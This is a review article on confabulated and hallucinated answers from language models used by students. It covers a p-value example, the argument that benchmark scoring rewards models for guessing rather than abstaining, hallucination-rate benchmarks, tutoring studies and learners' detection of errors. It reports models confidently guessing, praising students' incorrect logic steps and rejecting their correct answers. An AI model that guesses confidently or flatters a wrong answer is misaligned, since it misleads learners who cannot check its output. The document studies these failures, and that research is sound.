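# Confabulated answers from language models in learning, and whether uncertainty estimates can flag them

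## Confabulation, hallucination and the learner who cannot check

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. Students use these models much as they would use a tutor, to explain things they do not yet understand, and the explanations read well whether or not they are right. Some of the wrong ones are confabulations, which the model arrived at more or less by chance; it might have written something else if the student had asked again. Because this variation can be detected, researchers have built methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about an answer, hoping that a warning on doubtful answers will protect the reader. Whether a warning can help a student depends on which errors the models make and which of those the estimates detect.

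### How a model writes an answer

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities. For a question x and an answer s made up of tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

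P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Each factor is a token probability. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, choosing likely ones more often than unlikely ones. The temperature setting controls how often it passes over the most likely token, and a random seed (the number that starts the random draws) determines the result of each draw. Sampling means drawing several complete answers to the same question in this way.

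Two students who type the same question can therefore get different answers. An early difference can grow because each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that opens with "the probability that the hypothesis" is likely to continue differently from one that opens with "the probability of seeing". The two answers often say the same thing in different words, but they sometimes contradict each other.

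### The words for a wrong answer

"Hallucination" usually means any fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever its cause. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) objected that this groups together failures with different mechanisms. They focused on confabulations, which they defined as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the target of the drug sotorasib as the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as G12D, which is not. The definition excludes misconceptions learned from training data, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, though these may look the same as confabulations to a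 reader.

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning, every time. To identify these errors, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took the answer a model gives when the software always picks the most likely token, drew 15 more at a moderate temperature, and checked whether all 16 meant the same thing. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 agreed. The classification therefore depends partly on the number of samples. If a model gave the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 extra samples would repeat it in a little under half of such tests (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46), and a longer run of samples would probably include a different answer.

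The word confabulation comes from medicine. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Korsakoff first described it in amnesic patients, and in 1901 Bonhoeffer separated dream-like inventions from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that fills a gap in memory. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has frontal brain damage and sincerely says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. Asked how he then has four children, he replies, just as sincerely, that they are adopted, which is also false but supports his first answer.

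Several writers think "confabulation" is a better borrowed term than "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also objects that "hallucination" places the error in perception. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree, but they limit the likeness to observable behaviour, because patients and models both fill gaps with something plausible but do so by entirely different mechanisms. They add that a model repeating an error from its training data is misinformed rather than confabulating.

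Definitions of "confabulation" vary. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, applies the word to any false content that a system presents confidently, including misconceptions the system has learned. Technical work on uncertainty tends to use a narrower sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reserves the word for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that conflict when it is asked again. The narrower sense is the useful one for detecting errors, because it covers only those that repeating the question can expose.

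### A p-value of 0.03

Suppose a student in a first statistics course reads that a new revision method raised test scores (p = 0.03) and asks a language model what the number means. The correct answer is that if the method made no difference (the null hypothesis), chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one in 3% of such studies.

The table illustrates two ways a model can get this wrong. Both examples are invented and don't describe how any current model answers.

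| Sample | Changing version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A repeat of the study has a 3% chance of failing. | The null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. |
| 2 | The method raised scores by 3%. | It is 3% likely that the method does nothing. |
| 3 | If the method did nothing, a gap this large would turn up 3% of the time. | You can be 97% sure that the method has an effect. |

In the changing version, the samples differ in meaning, and one happens to be right. The wrong ones are confabulations. In the fixed version, all three samples state the same common misconception in different words, which makes it a self-consistent error.

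The misconception reverses a conditional probability. A p-value is the chance of getting data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, but the student wants the chance that the null hypothesis is true given the data. The two can differ widely. Suppose researchers test 1,000 revision methods, of which 900 do nothing. About 27 of the useless ones (3% of 900) will produce a p-value of 0.03 or lower by luck. If 70 of the 100 methods that work also do so, then 27 of the 97 apparent successes are useless, or 28%. Calculating that 28% requires the share of methods that work and the chance of detecting one that does, and the p-value contains neither.

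### Why the learner is badly placed

A statistician who reads the fixed answer sees the mistake at once, but the student asked because they don't know what a p-value is, so they lack the knowledge needed to judge the explanation. They have to rely on its fluency, its confident tone and its fit with their prior knowledge (what a learner already knows of a subject, which researchers usually measure with a pre-test). A model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, and fit can also mislead. The 3% misconception is appealing because it answers the question most people want a p-value to answer.

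A student who had some reason to doubt the answer could settle the matter with a textbook or a teacher. Asking the model again might also help, but only if its answer changes each time. Three incompatible definitions would show the student that something was wrong, though not which definition to keep. If the model gave the same wrong definition each time, asking again would only reassure the student.

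Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied a mock exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich, in which 70 students received feedback from GPT-4. The model had the lecturers' correct solutions as well as each student's answer, but 167 of 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) still contained at least one error. Some errors were easy to see and merely annoying, as when the feedback rejected "0.3021 euro" because the solution sheet had "30 cents". Others were harder to spot because they read like competent teaching. For example, eight pieces confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal variables, whose categories have none. Herklotz and colleagues expect these harder-to-spot errors to do more lasting damage because they "silently" put wrong concepts into students' minds, but the study did not measure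 what students believed afterwards.

By their counts, GPT-4's feedback was faulty for about 11% of the answers students had got wrong, against under 3% of those they had got right. Most of the faulty feedback in this exam went to students who had just shown that they did not know the answer. Neither figure is a guide to present error rates, because GPT-4 is an old model by now and two badly handled exam tasks account for more than a third of the faults.

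A programmer can run a faulty line of code from a model, see it fail and discard it, but a student who accepts a faulty explanation keeps it and reasons from it. A student who believes that p = 0.03 means the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true will probably go on to think that a 5% significance threshold means only one significant finding in twenty is false. The revision-method arithmetic shows how wrong that can be. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) describes misconceptions that compromise later learning as the worst case for tutoring by language models, but it raises this as a risk and does not test for it.

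### Right answers with wrong explanations

Suppose the student asks only whether a researcher using a 5% threshold should reject the null hypothesis. The model replies, "Yes, because there is only a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true." The answer is right, but the reason misinterprets the p-value. An exam marker who looks only at the "yes" would give full credit, even though a student who wanted to understand p-values has learned a misconception. The opposite also happens, when the model uses a sound method but gets the wrong answer through an arithmetic error. This does less harm to a student who wanted to learn the method.

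NIST guidance mentions a related hazard. A system may offer "confabulated logic" to support a wrong answer, much as Henry's adoption story supported his claim that he had been married for four months.

How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning depends heavily on the task and on how strict the marking is. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students mark solutions to 146 competition problems by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The final answer was right for 117 problems (80.1%), but only 49.6% of those right answers came with sound reasoning throughout. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right and none had a sound derivation. Solutions had to meet the standard of a proof, so a model that spotted a pattern in a few cases and guessed the rest failed even if the guess was right. *When Small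 Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces on easier material from three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers, depending on the model. These rates are specific to the models and marking rules used, and stronger models may do much better.

Besides a final answer, tutoring involves hints and replies, each of which can be wrong. When Gupta and colleagues gave college algebra problems to five OpenAI models, 85.5% of the final answers were right. In a separate test, people playing students asked for guidance without the answer, and only 56.6% of the resulting dialogues were free of errors. The tests used different procedures, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a dialogue having many more opportunities for error than a final answer.

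Anyone who measures uncertainty has to choose whether to compare the model's answers or the reasons it gives for them. Ten samples may all contain the answer "reject the null hypothesis" but have four different reasons among them. A method that compares only the answers will produce a high confidence score.

### Two ways to score an uncertainty estimate

A confidence score can come from several places:

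- the token probabilities;
- self-consistency, the share of samples that agree;
- semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings;
- stated confidence, which the model expresses in words or numbers;
- a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

Researchers judge all of them by two main yardsticks.

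Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains it with weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. Likewise, if a model gives 50 answers, each with 80% confidence, 40 should be right. If only 30 are, the model is overconfident.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three right answers have doubt scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.5 and 0.9, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher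 score in five of them (all except 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A confidence score can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, so a student can't use its confidence to tell which answers to distrust. If a model gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but a student who trusted the answers marked 98% would be wrong every time.

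To turn doubt scores into warnings, a designer has to pick a threshold. The system flags any answer whose score passes it, and a flag on a correct answer is a false alarm. The system can also abstain at that point, declining to answer or saying that it does not know. With the five scores above, a threshold of 0.55 flags the wrong answer at 0.9, misses the one at 0.5 and raises a false alarm at 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 catches both wrong answers, but the false alarm remains.

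## Why models give confident wrong explanations, and how often

Language models often answer questions when they lack the knowledge to do so, which increases students' need for doubt scores and flags. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. During post-training, developers adjust the base model to make it more useful and accurate, and they judge their progress largely by test scores. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would produce errors even if the text contained none, and that the tests then reward models for guessing.

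In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. These answers are confabulations in the narrow sense because they changed from one attempt to the next.

### Errors from flawless text

Pretraining aims to make a model match the distribution of its training text, meaning how likely each possible statement is. Kalai and colleagues set out to prove that a model that does this well will also write some falsehoods. A model can avoid errors altogether by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by copying passages from error-free training text, but it then fails to match the distribution.

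The proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements come from the training text and are therefore valid, and the other half are drawn at random from the E plausible errors. A language model can sort them because it gives every statement a probability. Statements with a probability above 1/E count as valid, and the rest as invalid.

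Mistakes in sorting imply mistakes in writing:

- When an error has a probability above 1/E, the sorter accepts it. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all the errors. There are E/10 of them, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model writes one of them more than 10% of the time.
- When a valid statement has a probability of 1/E or less, the sorter rejects it. Suppose such statements make up a tenth of the training text. A model that matches the text will also put about a tenth of its own probability below the threshold. If there are V valid statements in all, they can account for at most V/E of that tenth, and the rest goes to errors.

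Each half of the pile contributes half of the sorter's error rate, so adding the two cases together gives a factor of 2:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold as the gap between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. If the sorter mislabels 10% of the pile, the model's error rate must be at least 20% minus the two corrections.

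Both corrections, V/E and δ, are often small. V/E is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A large δ would mean that the model could fit the text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and pretraining finds such improvements. A base model that never erred would therefore have to be badly calibrated. Post-training can weaken this link between calibration and error. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the outputs they prefer.

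### Facts that appear only once

The sorter's error rate depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but learning some people's birthdays doesn't help it predict anyone else's. For facts like these, the error rate depends on how many are missing from the training text.

Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate for base models using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species so far, there is a roughly 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The formal theorem subtracts correction terms from this minimum. With 100 million training examples, they come to about two percentage points plus δ, a measure of the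 model's miscalibration.

By this reasoning, a model should rarely misstate what a p-value is, because the definition appears in so many textbooks and web pages. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, and most of what a first course covers is better documented than that. But the misconception about p-values is well documented too, and a model can copy an error from its training text. Kalai and colleagues call this problem "garbage in, garbage out" and do not treat it formally. They add that post-training removes some common misconceptions. Any that remain are likely to recur each time a student asks, whereas guesses at a birthday the model has not learned will vary.

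Some errors come from the model's design. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it had no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. A long statistics calculation is more like this task than like recalling someone's birthday, and more knowledge would not fix errors in it.

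### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

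Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both can answer 60 correctly. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four right by luck. The second scores higher, 64 points to 60, even though it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues propose to print a confidence target, t, with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is c, then

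expected score for answering = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is zero when c, the model's chance of being right, equals the threshold t, and positive only when c is higher. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3). A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under this rule, the cautious model in the example still scores 60 points, while the guesser scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

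Some school and university exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the target and that the main benchmarks should adopt this kind of scoring. They think a separate hallucination test does little while the scores that developers compete on still favour guessing.

### Objections to the argument

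Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, as some researchers and journalists have concluded, because their proof covers only base models. A program that answered questions only from a database or with a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would also be a poor tutor, so developers have to decide how much help to give up to avoid errors.

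The theory also defines truth oddly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier version, from 2024, a fact is whatever the source documents contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a new and correct example about p-values. The 2025 version partly avoids this objection because it requires the training text to be valid but allows true statements that the text lacks.

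The theory fits explanations less well than it fits single facts such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues count a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they concede that degrees of error would be more natural. Under their rule, a sound explanation of p-values with an arithmetic slip would count the same as one that gets the concept backwards, although the second would do a student far more harm.

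The argument about tests rests on incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under their scoring rule to see whether it guessed less. The rule also depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. A model that gave the 3% misconception a 95% chance of being right would exceed the 0.75 target and answer. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because an ordinary test still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing decisive.

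### How often current models are wrong

The testing company Artificial Analysis penalizes wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in 42 subjects, including law, health, and software engineering. The models had no search or other tools and were told to answer only if confident. Another model marked each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

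The designers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them on leading models to make sure the test was hard enough. One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The error rates are evidence of what models do at the edge of their knowledge, but they are little help in estimating how often a model would misstate a basic idea such as the definition of a p-value.

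Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results on a revised set of questions from October 2026, which leaves out some that had become too easy. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of those responses were wrong, not half of all responses. The share of all questions that a model got wrong is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not get right. Subtracting the net score from the percentage right gives the same figure, because the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

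Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table adds earlier results for comparison, with missing percentages calculated the same way.

| Model | Question set and date | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
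|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original, September 2026 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original, September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised, from October 2026 | 68% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised, from October 2026 | 59% | 11% | 5% |

Excluding partial answers and declined questions, about 24% of Fable 5.1's answers on the revised set were wrong, compared with about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Gemini 4 Carbon may therefore be safer for a student who can't check the answers, even though it is less knowledgeable.

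The penalty for errors also affects the ranking. Artificial Analysis deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' rule at t = 0.5. At t = 0.75, where each wrong answer loses three points, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. These scores are only illustrative, because a model told about the heavier penalty might abstain more often.

Higher accuracy does not necessarily come with fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions. It got 1.8 percentage points more right than Fable 5 and about 1.8 points more wrong, so the two changes cancelled out in the net score. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose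 by four points. A developer can therefore reduce guessing without losing right answers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that much guessing is avoidable, but it doesn't confirm that benchmarks were the cause.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked two newer models highest for accuracy on the revised questions, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable 5.1 had already reached 68%, so both presumably get less than a third of the questions wrong. The exact share of wrong answers can't be worked out from accuracy alone, because accuracy counts an abstention the same as a false answer.

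Hallucination rates from different sources are comparable only if they use the same definition. OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Within days, Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. The gap between OpenAI's figures and Artificial Analysis's is too wide for them to describe the same thing.

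### Errors in tutoring

Students mostly ask about well-documented material, but a tutor also has to give explanations with many steps and judge the student's replies. Gupta and colleagues studied role-played algebra tutoring, which required both, using 30 problems and five OpenAI models. The models are all old now: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from 2023, GPT-4o from May 2024, and o1-mini and o1-preview from September 2024.

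The models reached the right final answer in 88.6% of the 150 dialogues, but only 56.6% of the dialogues were free of errors throughout. Both figures come from the same conversations, so this comparison is cleaner than the one with the separate problem-solving test. GPT-4o did best, with 93% of final answers right and about 75% of dialogues free of errors. The figures for individual models are rough, since one reviewer passed 22 of o1-preview's 30 dialogues and the other passed 15.

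Length alone could produce much of the gap. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being right, a dialogue with eleven replies would be free of errors only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57).

The reviewers also rated the models' teaching on clarity, feedback, support, strategy and encouragement. They judged 90% of the dialogues to be high quality even though more than 40% contained a mistake, so teaching quality was a poor guide to correctness. Some of the mistakes would have been especially confusing for a learner. In four cases a model reached a wrong conclusion and refused to accept the student's correct answer, and in three it marked correct intermediate steps as wrong.

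Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, studied how models judge students' work. They took 516 unfinished proofs in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") from the records of a tutoring system at an American university. Seven language models, each playing the role of a student, proposed a next step for every proof. Each model then gave feedback on its own steps under three conditions, producing 10,836 pieces of feedback. A computer can list every valid next step in this logic, so the researchers could check each verdict. They sorted the steps into optimal ones, valid ones that did not bring the proof closer to its end, and incorrect ones.

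The models almost always recognised optimal steps, but did much worse on the rest.

| Model and release date | Incorrect steps accepted | Valid but indirect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 71% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 69% | 17% |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 54% | 26% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 29% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 28% | 55% |
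| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 6% | 91% |

Llama rejected nearly everything that deviated from the expected path, so its low rate in the first column does not indicate good judgement. Yasir and colleagues also note that its results are based on fewer than 50 cases.

In one case, the simulated student started from "it is not the case that G is false and B is true" and concluded that G and B are both true. That does not follow, because the statement also holds if both are false. The feedback began "Great job applying double negation here!" and would have made a real student more confident in the mistake.

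Real students might get better feedback than this. A model that misapplies a rule when it plays the student is likely to miss that mistake when it plays the tutor, so having each model judge its own steps probably raised the rate at which it accepted errors. The models are also one and a half to three years old, and newer ones may do much better. Yasir and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make the results repeatable, so the study can't show whether a model would have changed its verdict if asked again with some randomness.

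Giving the models the expert's answer did not solve the problem. In one condition they saw only the expert's next step, in a second they also saw the rule and earlier statements that justified it, and in a third they also saw the feedback from the first condition. The models classified the steps about equally well in all three. GPT-4 also had the lecturers' solutions when it gave its faulty feedback in the Munich statistics exam. Course materials can supply facts a model lacks, but the model still has to work out whether a student's differently worded or less direct answer is also right.

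## Whether students notice wrong answers

A wrong explanation does less damage if the student spots it. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how often learners do so in conditions close to ordinary online study. The study's chatbot, built to help people learn introductory statistics, was programmed to make factual errors.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

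The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems on a site resembling the online course platform Coursera, and could ask the chatbot for help when they wanted it. Some of its answers contained a specific error that the researchers had designed for the topic. Participants could check answers with an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button below it for reporting problems. The researchers told participants to press it whenever they noticed a problem, and offered a small bonus for doing so.

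Learners had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News article from the university where lead researcher Tiffany Li works. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a control group that encountered none. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors reduced learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the work. Some misled learners may have concluded that they were bad at statistics.

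These learners had more reason to look for errors than most students do. Someone studying at home has a textbook and a search engine but isn't paid to find mistakes. The 15% also depends on which errors the researchers chose, and a different set might have been easier or harder to spot.

### Unreported and unnoticed errors

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, because they ignored the answer and moved on or felt too unsure to press the button. The practice results give a rough idea of how many learners saw through the errors. If everyone who saw through an error scored as well as the control group, and everyone else got the problem wrong, between 38% and 50% of learners would have had to see through the error to produce an average of 25% to 30% (25/66 and 30/60). The real share was probably lower, because some misled learners must have reached the right answer anyway.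 Silent noticing could therefore account for part of the gap between 15% and 100%, but at least half of the learners either missed the error or couldn't recover from it.

The study was a quasi-experiment, so learners were not assigned to groups purely at random, and the groups might have differed in other ways, such as how much statistics they already knew. Li and colleagues used Bayesian causal inference, statistical methods that can adjust only for differences the researchers measured. Unmeasured differences are unlikely to explain a gap of at least 30 percentage points on the same problems, but they make its exact size uncertain. The learners also had the chatbot available while solving these problems, so they may have lost some marks by copying wrong answers without believing them. Errors did little harm in some other experiments.

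Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, but the larger drops in practice scores were among women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics. These are different groups, which is another reason not to treat reports as a direct measure of harm. The group comparisons are less certain than the overall result because they divide 177 people into several groups.

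### Why learners do not check

In the interviews, some learners said they checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. A beginner who has never encountered p-values knows nothing that would conflict with a wrong definition. One who already holds the 3% misconception will find that the chatbot's answer matches it, and will be even less inclined to open the textbook.

Other learners assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Li told Stevens News that chatbots sound eloquent and confident, which makes them seem competent. Learners who trusted the chatbot less more often reported its errors correctly. Distrust may have made them read more carefully, but they may also have distrusted it because they knew enough to see that something was wrong.

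Checking also takes effort. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that express uncertainty in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, and attribute missed errors to overtrust, cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains. A learner who is struggling to follow an explanation has little attention left for testing it, and looking it up delays the next problem.

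Trusting a chatbot can be sensible even though it sometimes gives wrong answers. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a Chinese middle-school student described choosing option B on a question they were unsure about, then hearing from the chatbot that the answer was D. "I'll definitely believe it," the student said. If the student would be right 40% of the time on such questions and the chatbot 90%, the student would get more answers right by always believing the chatbot. But one answer in ten would still be wrong, and the student wouldn't know which. General advice to be sceptical doesn't solve this, because doubting every answer equally doesn't help the student find the wrong one.

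In some subjects, students can check an answer without relying on their own knowledge. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) describes 14 students who used ChatGPT with Dafny, a programming language that can automatically check proofs about a program. Half trusted ChatGPT and half did not. Two said they trusted it because they could run its suggestions through Dafny's checker. Another, who was not comfortable with Dafny, said, "I have to trust."

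Li suggests that instructors might keep chatbots out of the first encounter with a concept and bring them in later, such as when students prepare for a test. Students would then have some knowledge to check answers against, but they would lose access to the explanations when they most want them. Teachers may be less worried. For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed 23 educators between November 2023 and February 2024. The educators felt best equipped to deal with technical problems, including hallucinations, through their teaching, and were more concerned about broader effects, such as students learning less. However, a teacher who can correct a misconception that comes up in class or homework has no occasion to correct one that a student gets from a chatbot at home if the topic never comes up again.

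### When students are asked to judge

Students do much better when their task is to judge the answer. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) tested 38 engineering students on four solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism. Each subject had one correct and one incorrect solution. Every student had taken or was taking a course in at least one of the subjects. Without using AI tools, they said whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

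| Solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%), so they were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. The paper's discussion section also says this, but one sentence in its results section says the opposite.

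Several differences could explain why these students rejected about 92% of wrong solutions while Li's learners reported about 15% of errors. The engineering students knew their job was to judge solutions, whereas Li's learners had to look for errors while trying to learn. The engineering problems were multiple-choice, so students could work out the answer and check whether their choice matched the solution's. Most importantly, the engineering students had already studied at least some of the material.

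The students were also quick to reject solutions, including correct ones. Half of the solutions in the survey were wrong, a far higher share than students would usually see. At the survey's rejection rates, a student who saw 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, would reject about 5 wrong answers and 20 right ones. In practice, students would probably grow less suspicious as errors became rarer, and so miss more of them.

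The survey does show that students can catch errors that asking the model again would not expose. Before the survey, Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 46 questions, 100 times each. The model chose the right option in 76% of trials in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. On two mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. Both wrong solutions in the survey came from questions on which GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer in most trials. Agreement between samples would have made these answers look fairly trustworthy, but about nine in ten students rejected them.

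Students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were highly confident in most of their judgements, right or wrong, including several of the six in which they accepted a wrong solution. Students who used AI more often also made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.36, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Deutsch and Oca interpret this as weaker detection of hallucinations. But each student's score covers all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right solutions, so the correlation could instead mean that frequent users were too suspicious. With 38 students and four solutions, the survey is too small to show which explanation is right.

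### Knowledge and fluency in physics

*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) reports an older experiment that gives more detail on how prior knowledge affects whether students notice wrong answers. In February 2023, the researchers showed 102 physics students at the University of Göttingen four answers to each of three questions and told them that ChatGPT had written them all. The researchers had actually written one of the four answers to each question, which was correct. The other three came from an early version of ChatGPT and were all wrong, incomplete or misleading. The students rated the accuracy and the language of each answer from 1 to 5.

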